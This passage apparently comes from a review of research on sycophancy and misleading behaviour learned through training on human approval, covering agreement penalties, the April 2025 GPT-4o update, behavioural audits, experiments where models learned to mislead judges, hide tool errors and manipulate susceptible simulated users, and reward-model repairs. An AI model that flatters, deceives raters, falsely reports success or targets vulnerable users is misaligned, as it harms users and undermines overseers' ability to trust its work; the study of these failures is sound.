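In general, Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to the ordinary trained policy, as measured by KL divergence, among those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does. They prove that there is only one such policy, and that a developer can obtain it by training on the corrected reward r − λA, with

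λ = (1/τ) ln(m₁ / m₀),

or λ = 0 if this is negative. The penalty changes the balance between agreeing answers and corrections but leaves the relative odds within each group untouched, so whatever else the reward taught about good answers remains. In the example with the charming answers, the right penalty is zero at τ = 1 and 1.08 at τ = 5, so a developer can't choose it once and then increase the optimisation pressure. The exact formula also requires a separate λ for every prompt, which is impractical. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief, chosen to keep the average rate of agreement from rising.

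This correction only prevents agreement from increasing. If the base policy already agrees with 30% of false beliefs, the corrected policy will too. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in the small models they tested was present before preference training. A larger penalty can reduce agreement below the base policy's level. In the two-group example at τ = 5, a penalty of 0.675 would reduce it to 10%.

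#### What the detector has to recognise

Computing A is the hard part. During training, a program has to decide whether each answer endorses the user's belief, and the penalty should apply only when that belief is false. If the penalty also applied to true beliefs, the model would learn to disagree with users who are right. Fein and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to remove agreement from reward models.

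A model can also endorse a user's view indirectly, by mentioning only the facts that support it without saying that the user is right. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will miss some cases like this, and that a model trained against the detector may learn to exploit these errors.

Suppose that in the two-group example, half of the agreeing answers are blunt and half indirect, and the detector catches only the blunt ones. With the penalty of 0.405 and τ = 5, blunt agreement falls from 15% of answers to 7.5%, while indirect agreement rises from 15% to 57%. The developer, who can measure only blunt agreement, would see sycophancy halve, although the true rate had risen from 30% to 65%.

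#### An experiment with poems

Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a similar penalty in practice in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers using the internal state of UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model. The probe gave each answer a sycophancy score, and they subtracted a multiple of this score from the reward. They chose the multiple so that the penalty varied, on average, three quarters as much as the original reward across different answers to the same request.

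In the test, a language model gave feedback on each of 300 poems three times: once without the user's opinion, once with a note that the user really liked the poem, and once with a note that the user really disliked it. GPT-4 judged how often the feedback with each note was more positive than the feedback without one. The difference between the two rates, the *positivity gap*, would be close to zero for a model that ignored the user's opinion and 100 percentage points for one that followed it completely.

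Papadatos and Freedman then used best-of-n sampling with n up to 32. As n increased, the gap widened with the original reward and narrowed with the corrected one. This is good evidence that a probe can detect something about sycophancy that survives moderate selection. But choosing the best of 32 answers is a mild test, with a KL divergence of about 2.5 nats, and it gives a policy no chance to learn to get around the probe. Papadatos and Freedman also note that probes can be brittle.

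Using opinions about poems also avoids having to decide when the user is wrong. The probe's penalty applied whatever the user believed, and its size did not come from the formula for the smallest sufficient correction. Papadatos and Freedman left for later work the question of whether the penalty harmed other qualities of the feedback. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their own correction on a real model, so it is still unknown whether the smallest penalty preserves more of what preference training teaches than a cruder one does.

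### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind in a public product was an update to GPT-4o, the model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

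OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of the chatbot develops over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training in more detail. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

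A change in weights can have this effect even if every signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal puts corrections 0.3 points ahead, and users' ratings put agreement 0.9 points ahead. With weights of 80% and 20%, corrections lead by 0.06. With weights of 70% and 30%, agreement leads by 0.06. Starting from a base rate of 30%, a model at τ = 5 would agree 24% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second. (OpenAI has not published its weights or scores, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.)

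#### What the tests missed

OpenAI's automated tests before the release generally gave good results, including those for behaviour. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, despite the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

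The user trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. OpenAI measures such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial, however many users take part. The expert testers judged the model against the company's written principles, which discourage sycophancy, so their unease was a different kind of evidence.

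The company promised to include sycophancy tests in its approval process, to treat behavioural problems as grounds for stopping a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and said it was revising how it used feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. This change would bring the signal closer to what users want on reflection, but users who come to depend on flattery may report being satisfied for a long time.

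The episode fits the account by Shapira and colleagues, including their conjecture about users who label answers to their own prompts, but it is weak evidence for that conjecture. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

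### Sycophancy in system cards

Developers now report some results on sycophancy in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic included sycophancy in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, the previous model in the series, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising in tone.

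Anthropic measures such traits with an automated behavioural audit, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The audit uses about 1,600 scenarios, most of them written by hand. An investigator model acts out each scenario with the model under test. It plays the user, sometimes simulates tool results, and can restart the conversation to try a different approach. Two runs per scenario make about 3,200 sessions. A judge model then reads the transcripts and scores the behaviour on several dozen scales. For Opus 5, the investigators were versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos models, and the judge was Mythos 5.

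An audit like this can catch sycophancy that builds up over a conversation, which a single factual question with the user's opinion attached would miss. Its scores are hard to interpret by themselves because the judge scores nearly every transcript on every scale, even when the scenario gives the model little opportunity for the behaviour. An average therefore depends heavily on the mix of scenarios, so Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. They are not estimates of how often a model flatters its real users.

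The judge is also a learned stand-in for human judgement, from the same family as the model it judges. If both have learned to treat a subtle kind of endorsement as ordinary politeness, the audit will miss it. A new model also differs from its predecessor in many ways, so an improvement could come from a change to the raters, the reward model, the penalty or something else. Testing the mechanism would require the reward model's scores for answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user, and results for the same model before and after preference training.

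The wet-blanket scale is a check against the opposite mistake, because a developer could reduce measured sycophancy by making a model colder or making it disagree more often, without making it any better at recognising when users are wrong. Opus 5 scored better than Mythos 5 on most of the audit's main measures of alignment, but worse on wet-blanket responses and condescension. Some Anthropic staff had also complained of a condescending tone, especially in earlier versions. The company does not attribute this to its efforts against sycophancy.

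## Whether training on approval teaches models to mislead their raters

A sycophantic answer wins approval by repeating what the user already believes. A model could also win approval by convincing its rater of something false, for example that a faulty program works. If training encourages this, human checks become less reliable as training goes on, because the remaining errors are the ones raters don't notice.

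### What raters can't see

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse a theoretical model in which a policy sees everything relevant to a task and a rater sees only part of it. The rater uses that part to form a belief about what happened, and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. The rater chooses between two pieces of work according to the Bradley–Terry rule, with these expected values as the scores. Lang and colleagues call this model optimistic because real raters make other mistakes too.

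Let O be the average amount by which the rater overestimates a policy's work, and U the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Then

apparent value = true value + O − U.

If comparisons are unlimited and the same events always look the same to the rater, ordinary RLHF favours the policy with the highest apparent value. When the best policy appears less valuable than the favoured one, the favoured policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value, so its O − U must be larger than the best policy's. Either the rater overestimates its work more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, or the rater underestimates its work less, at the expense of the work itself, which they call *overjustification*. A doctoral student overjustifies if she spends her whole meeting with her supervisor going over last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

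In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the rater reads. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed attempt.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, skipping the package 0, a failure with visible errors −4, and a failure with hidden errors −6. Half of all attempts succeed. Installing openly is then worth 1 point on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure values that log at −1.2. To this rater, hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 2.4 points on average. Hiding errors scores better than installing openly unless the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds. In a small simulation of this example, Lang and colleagues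 found that the trained policy stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicts.

Raters can also be too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the rater distrusts silence too much, the assistant learns to print long logs that nobody wants to read. A rater would value the policy's work correctly on average only if they knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. Real raters can't know its behavior exactly, and the policy keeps changing during training.

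A developer who knew what raters believe could only partly correct for those beliefs. A successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the assistant would have hidden errors, so their comparisons can't show how much they would mind the difference. In four simulated cases, the standard method never found the best policy. A method that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The same problems affect direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same judgements.

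A policy counts as deceptive here if it gets a higher score by causing false beliefs, whether or not it intends to. The theorem concerns the policy that scores highest on a flawed signal, so it does not show whether real training finds such a policy or how much raters would overestimate it.

### An experiment with human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with people on two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model answered questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

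The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model for each task with PPO. For QuALITY they tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and a general one trained on comparisons by Chatbot Arena users. For APPS they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they used an automated imitation of human checking. People in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 for another person's verdicts and 0.49 for true correctness.

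Thirty-five experienced readers judged the finished models on QuALITY, and ten students with Python experience judged them on APPS. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, although reading all of it would take about 15 minutes. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

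Judges accepted more answers after training in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Setting | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before → after (%) | Wrong answers accepted, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
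| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The readers were not much better than chance even before the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, and they were worse than chance afterwards.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the change. Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The figures for wrong answers are based on only about 100 questions per setting, but gaps of 18 to 24 points are probably too large to be mostly chance. The evidence is weakest for APPS, which had only ten judges.

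Wen and colleagues also looked at how training changed the answers. On QuALITY, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but what it invented after training was more relevant and convincing. It also no longer switched sides partway through an argument. On APPS, the programs it wrote after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied more on running tests. One of these programs passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its code was clear enough that judges could easily find the mistake.

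As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for true correctness instead. Correctness improved, and judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the imitation rewards. This suggests that flaws in those rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. They then tried to detect misleading programs from the model's internal state. A method that works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than guessing on theirs.

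### A re-examination of the evidence

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) that faults in the training setup may explain much of this result, though they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They had wanted to build on the experiment and started by running its code for QuALITY with the general reward model.

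At first the replication showed the same pattern as the original, with reward rising and accuracy falling somewhat. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Even the published starting model, before any reinforcement learning, chose B 88.5% of the time. If the correct answers are evenly split, a model that always picks the same letter will be right about half the time, regardless of what is in the stories.

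The code cut every story after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage, although the model could take in 4,096. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened versions did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument they were scoring, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

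In this experiment, the policy usually couldn't determine the right answer either, and it learned to argue well for a guess, which is a kind of bluffing. Lang and colleagues describe a slightly different situation, in which the policy has information the rater lacks. The experiment can't show whether a model that could work out the right answer would learn to argue for the wrong one.

Chandna and colleagues also complain that the paper never mentions these restrictions. An appendix table lists the reward models' inputs and leaves out the story. But it also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so readers could hardly have worked out what happened.

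#### What changed in the rerun

For their own version, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the prompts to include a system for marking which quotations really came from the story. Accuracy now rose together with the reward, from 49% to 72%. (A training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%.)

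They then restored the shortened stories and again withheld the story from the reward model, but kept the other changes. Accuracy dropped to little better than chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. With the original code, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but this time it did not. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original pattern, although the researchers claim in their summary of the re-examination that it does. The newer model or the new prompts must also have mattered, but the researchers lacked the computing budget to test them separately.

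The rerun's two larger limits are that it covers only one of the three settings and had no human judges. Wen and colleagues claimed that approval rose without a matching rise in correctness, and that people accepted more of the wrong answers. A run in which the reward rises and accuracy stays near chance is compatible with both claims.

Even the successful run can't rule out the second claim, because a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing. Suppose the share of answers that are wrong falls from 50% to 28%, while the share of wrong answers that people accept rises from 45% to 70%. Accepted wrong answers would then fall from 22.5% to 19.6% of all answers, even though people would be much worse at catching mistakes.

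The programming result faces a milder objection. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this setting. These limits seem unlikely to explain most of the effect, since a reward for passing two easy tests would favour programs that pass easy tests anyway, and the judges mostly wrote easy tests. The result is still some evidence of what happens when raters check programs lightly, but the reward came from a rule designed to resemble such raters, not from their actual verdicts.

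Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information on purpose, because real raters also lack time and context and can't check a long article for every argument they judge. This is a reasonable defence of a reward model that lacks the story, though a hurried reader can still look up a quotation. It is a weaker defence of hiding most of the story from the policy, since a developer who wants correct answers would normally supply the text that the question is about. The paper had presented its method as a standard training pipeline, which is hard to accept for QuALITY.

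### Training on simulated users

Raters may be easier to mislead when they are also the chatbot's users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small public model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. After each round, the researchers updated the model, using the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones, and then collected new conversations.

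They built four settings in which they expected trouble, and the model learned harmful behaviour in all of them, often within a few rounds:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for something harmful. The model told a chef who had given up heroin after an overdose that a small dose before a critic's visit was a great idea.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The model claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of it.
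- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to do something risky, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they had done it. The model learned to leave out the dangers.
- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with whatever the user seemed to think, including that violence is necessary.

The booking setting closely resembles the installation example in the theory, with a hidden tool error in place of a hidden error message. The user rates the conversation before finding out there is no table at the restaurant.

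#### Targeting susceptible users

Since not every user in the therapy setting would realistically reward harmful encouragement, the researchers ran a version in which only 2% did. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations contained clues about each user's character. The model learned to behave harmfully with the 2% and appropriately with the rest. When a man described as independent asked for help with his temper, it praised him for recognising the problem and offered to explore the causes. It told an otherwise identical man, described as gullible, that his staff and family were to blame and that he should assert his dominance.

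The formula for the ideal policy explains why 2% can be enough. It reweights answers separately for each prompt, and the prompt includes what the chatbot remembers about the user, so ratings from the other 98% of users belong to different prompts and don't count against the harmful answer. In practice the model has to learn to tell the two groups apart, which was a bit harder in some follow-up experiments with subtler clues. But the model could also use clues from the user's later messages when the first ones contained none.

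#### Safeguards that fell short

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to the training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, the model's behaviour in the therapy setting improved only a little. They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which it judged the model's behaviour harmful, and tested four versions of this filter. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage users from booking. When one user worried that subtitles might be tiring, it agreed and suggested that he try a short film before buying a festival pass.

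Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the damage. On one sycophancy test, where a higher score is worse, the model scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training with 2% susceptible users. Adding safety data in the therapy setting lowered the score to 0.06, but the model remained harmful there, so a developer who relied on this test would have thought the problem was solved. Another model, reading conversations like those in training, could recognise the openly harmful answers but often missed the subtler manipulation.

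The main weakness of the study is that the researchers chose what the simulated users would reward. It shows what training does if some users reward harmful answers and the model can identify them, but not how many real users are like this. Williams and colleagues cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as support for the realism of their results, but the re-examination has weakened that support. Carroll worked on both the simulation and the re-examination. The flattering GPT-4o update is better support, though it involved flattery more than targeted deception.

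### Why users and annotators differ

A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. Williams and colleagues therefore expect annotators to be harder to exploit than users. Suppose 2% of annotators prefer a manipulative answer and 98% prefer an honest one. The reward model then scores the honest answer ln(98/2) = 3.89 points higher, and training makes the manipulative answer rarer. With user feedback, the same 2% can determine how the model treats people like themselves. Annotators who hold their own conversations with a model are an exception, because those conversations reveal something about them.

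Developers also have more control over annotators than over users. They can show annotators the tool errors that users don't see, give them more time, or pay them to check sources. Users rate whatever is in front of them, often before they know how things turned out. But annotators can still be misled, because their time is limited and training can exploit errors that nearly everyone overlooks.

In theory, then, training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead annotators, but the size of the effect in a well-built training pipeline is not established. A good test would give the policy all the material it needs and train it on the verdicts of raters with realistic time limits. It would also have to measure how many wrong answers people accept before and after training, because accuracy alone would not show whether the model's mistakes had become harder to spot.

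## Repairing reward models and limiting optimisation against them

Developers can change the labels, how the reward model learns from them, or how hard they optimise the policy against the reward model. Fixing a later step usually leaves earlier errors in place. For example, a reward model that completely ignored response length would still favour answers that repeat a false belief most raters share.

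### Adding expert labels

Developers can reduce raters' mistakes by asking experts, but they usually have only a few expert labels and many cheap ones, and simply pooling the two achieves little.

Suppose crowdworkers prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it 60% of the time, and experts prefer it 20% of the time. With 10,000 labels from crowdworkers and 500 from experts, the agreeing answer wins 58% of the pooled comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.33 points higher. Each expert label would have to count about seven times as much as a crowdworker label for the correcting answer to score higher.

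A better plan is to learn from the cheap labels wherever crowdworkers and experts agree, and to use the expert labels only to estimate the difference between the two groups. This works when the crowdworkers' errors follow a pattern simple enough for a few expert labels to reveal. If crowdworkers add the same bonus for agreement on every topic, the developer can estimate the experts' own gap from 500 expert labels as −1.39 points, with a standard error of 0.11, and subtract the right bonus everywhere. But if the bonus differs across 100 topics, there are only five expert labels for each, the standard error is 1.1 points, and the estimates are nearly useless. Written comments could make such patterns easier to find, since experts can use them to name the fault behind a choice.

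### Training reward models to ignore shortcuts

Most recent repairs keep the labels and change how the reward model learns from them. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, start from the idea that a good reward model should be invariant to changes that don't affect an answer's quality. It should give an answer the same score after it is padded or made more flattering. Nobody can average over every possible change like this, so their method, PRISM, measures surface features directly. It counts characters, computes the share of distinct words, and has GPT-4o rate qualities such as flattery from 0 to 10.

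PRISM then adds two terms to the usual loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁S) + λ₂C.

S measures how similar the two answers are in their surface features. It is 1 if they match exactly and close to 0 if they differ a lot. Subtracting it means the chosen answer needs a larger lead when the two look alike, because surface features can't explain the rater's choice in those pairs. The effect is small because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. If the chosen answer already leads by one point, the term makes the push to widen that lead at most 7% stronger.

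C is the sum of the squared correlations between the score and each feature, computed over a batch of answers. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to C, and a correlation of 0.1 adds only 0.01, so training concentrates on reducing the strongest correlations. But C also penalises the correlation with length that arises when better answers are longer. The features that GPT-4o rates include helpfulness and creativity, and it seems odd to want a reward model to ignore these.

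PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, whose questions differ from the training data, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model built on the same eight-billion-parameter network. PRISM also had the highest average of 13 reward models on RM-Bench, a test designed to separate substance from style, at 71.0% against 70.1% for the next best. But on RM-Bench's hard level, where style tends to favour the wrong answer, it ranked 46.9% of pairs correctly, which is below chance, and five of the other models did better.

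Ye and colleagues also used PRISM to choose the best of eight answers and to label pairs for direct preference optimisation. Both resulting policies won more comparisons than policies based on three other reward models. However, choosing the best of eight is a mild test, because the KL divergence from the original policy is only 1.2 nats.

#### Testing the reward model as it learns

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) take a counterfactual approach in *DynaCF*, asking what score the reward model would have given if only the answer's presentation had been different. Before training, they use simple rules to produce several plainer versions of each chosen answer. The rules strip out headings and bullet points, shorten repetitive text, and replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. For maths and code, they use a version only if it keeps every number and most of the original wording.

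During training, the current reward model scores the original answer and the plainer versions against the same rejected answer. Suppose the original leads by 1.2 points, and two plainer versions lead by 0.9 and 0.7. The lead changes by 0.4 points on average, so the pair gets a weight of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 in the loss. If the lead changes more, or a plainer version loses to the rejected answer, the weight falls further, but never below 0.1. The raters' label stays the same, but the reward model learns less from pairs whose lead depends on presentation.

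The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench with the ordinary loss and with DynaCF.

| Reward model | Hard level, ordinary (%) | Hard level, DynaCF (%) | Overall, ordinary (%) | Overall, DynaCF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.3 | 50.0 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 54.4 | 72.2 | 74.2 |

These are useful gains for about 12% more computation, though on the hard level the smaller model only rises from below chance to chance. The gains also shrink as models get larger. On RewardBench 2, the four-billion-parameter model improved by 2.6 points and the eight-billion-parameter model by 0.1.

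When Liu and colleagues computed the weights once, before training, overall accuracy fell to 66.4%, below that of the ordinary loss. A reward model that has not yet learned any shortcuts can't be used to identify which pairs will teach them. Using the plainer versions as extra training pairs also worked less well than using them only to set weights. The method tests only chosen answers, so it misses shortcuts that count against rejected ones. The researchers have not trained a policy with the resulting reward models.

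#### Separating information inside the network

Two other methods work on the reward model's internal state. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits this state into a "causal" part, which determines the score, and a "non-causal" part. A second network tries to predict the raters' choices from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the split so that this network fails. The two parts together must still contain enough information to reconstruct the original state.

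This approach doesn't require anyone to list the shortcuts in advance. But the objective may not do what its name suggests. Length predicts raters' choices in most datasets, so training will remove information about length from the non-causal part, but nothing specifically removes it from the causal part. A general penalty on the amount of information in the causal part may remove some of it.

The results are better than one would expect from this argument. On unfamiliar maths datasets, accuracy rose from 83.0% for a standard reward model to 85.6%, and on unfamiliar dialogue from 59.7% to 62.3%. The researchers also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. On test data with the phrase spread evenly, the standard model lost 11.4 points of accuracy and the researchers' model lost 1.7. A fixed phrase is much easier to isolate than agreement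 with a false belief, so this result is weak evidence about sycophancy in general.

In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) require the developer to name the bias. For length, a small classifier predicts which of two answers is longer from the difference between the reward model's internal states for each. The reward model is trained to predict the raters' choices while making the classifier's task as hard as possible. This training reduces an upper bound on the mutual information between the internal states and the bias, so it can catch relationships that a correlation would miss.

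The correlation between length and score on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. Neither figure shows how much of the correlation is bias. Policies trained with PPO on the corrected reward model averaged 66.2% over nine benchmarks, against a baseline of 62.8%, but about three quarters of the gain came from one quiz benchmark. When a fixed penalty for length was subtracted from the reward instead, the average fell to 61.4%. With a different starting policy, the same penalty raised the average slightly.

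Accuracy tests can miss serious failures. Yang and colleagues also tested InfoRM, an older method that compresses the internal state without separating it into parts. On the unfamiliar maths datasets, it ranked 82.5% of pairs correctly, almost the same as the standard reward model. A policy trained with the standard model answered 83.1% of questions correctly, but one trained with InfoRM fell from 80.0% before reinforcement learning to 49.9% after it. Li and colleagues saw no such collapse with InfoRM in their experiments, so the failure depends on the setup and is harder to predict.

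### When removing one bias strengthens another

The main objection to all these repairs comes from Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They argue that removing a shortcut from the reward doesn't remove the pressure to find one. Shortcuts are correlated with each other, so a policy that can no longer gain from length may turn to confidence. They call this *reward bias substitution* and distinguish six outcomes of a repair:

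| True quality of the policy's answers | Other shortcut features unchanged | Another shortcut feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

#### A length penalty in training

To demonstrate harmful substitution, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small public model, on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens and ran each version four times for 600 steps.

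| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answers in the model's own words | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer is given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and the researchers detected no change in sycophancy. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the repair a success. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the damage.

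It is less certain that the damage happened because optimisation moved from length to confidence. Expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty removes some hedging directly, however the reward model scores confidence. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which might explain part of the 15-point fall on TriviaQA. The choice of reward model probably contributed too, since *One Bias After Another* had found that this one strongly penalises hedging. Training with the length penalty but no reward model would help to separate these explanations, although the result is equally bad for the developer in each case.

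#### Why ordinary benchmarks miss it

Reward-model benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, whereas the effect of a repair depends on the answers that the policy itself writes. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for each standard deviation of length, and a repair removes exactly this bonus. If length and confidence are normally distributed in the base policy's answers, the ideal policy's average confidence changes by

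−0.5 × τ × (correlation between length and confidence),

measured in standard deviations. At τ = 2, confidence rises by 0.4 if the base policy's shorter answers tend to be its more confident ones, with a correlation of −0.4. It falls by 0.4 if the correlation is +0.4, and stays the same if there is none. A benchmark built from other models' answers doesn't contain this correlation.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version. They construct four cases that share a reward model, repair and benchmark and differ only in the base policy. The repair succeeds in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, and leads to substitution and overcorrection in the other two. Any score computed from the benchmark is the same in all four cases, even one that uses the true quality of the benchmark's answers.

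They also prove that one can tell the outcomes apart by measuring true quality and the other shortcut features in the policy's own answers, with and without the repair. This follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes, and the test is hard to carry out because developers can't easily measure true quality. Developers also have to know which other features to measure, so a test that finds no substitution rules it out only among the features measured.

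#### Evidence from published repairs

The researchers re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models, using best-of-n sampling. One was the probe method from *One Bias After Another*, which Lamparth and Fein had helped to develop. The other estimates the score expected from an answer's length and subtracts it from the actual score. On one set of prompts, this method reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled.

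Selection happens among answers to the same prompt, and there four of the five reward models ended up favouring shorter answers. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length bias. Win rates adjusted for length fell below the baseline in two cases and rose in two others. On school maths problems, one reward model's accuracy in selecting solutions dropped by 3.6 points. The experiment didn't track other features, so these failures could be either overcorrection or substitution. The probe method did better and still improved quality for four of the five reward models.

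Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on repairs. In five, counting the two re-tested methods, the policy's true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported that the policy improved, but not enough about other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure the policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence. The review makes a strong case that the field has been testing its repairs badly, but it doesn't show how often substitution happens.

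Length may be linked to other shortcuts besides confidence. In 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts whose writers were judged to be in the wrong, those that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than comparable answers that didn't. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although it didn't clearly do so in the training experiment. The agreement penalty proposed by Shapira and colleagues could have similar side effects, so a developer using it would need to check for changes in tone, length and confidence.

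### Optimising more cautiously

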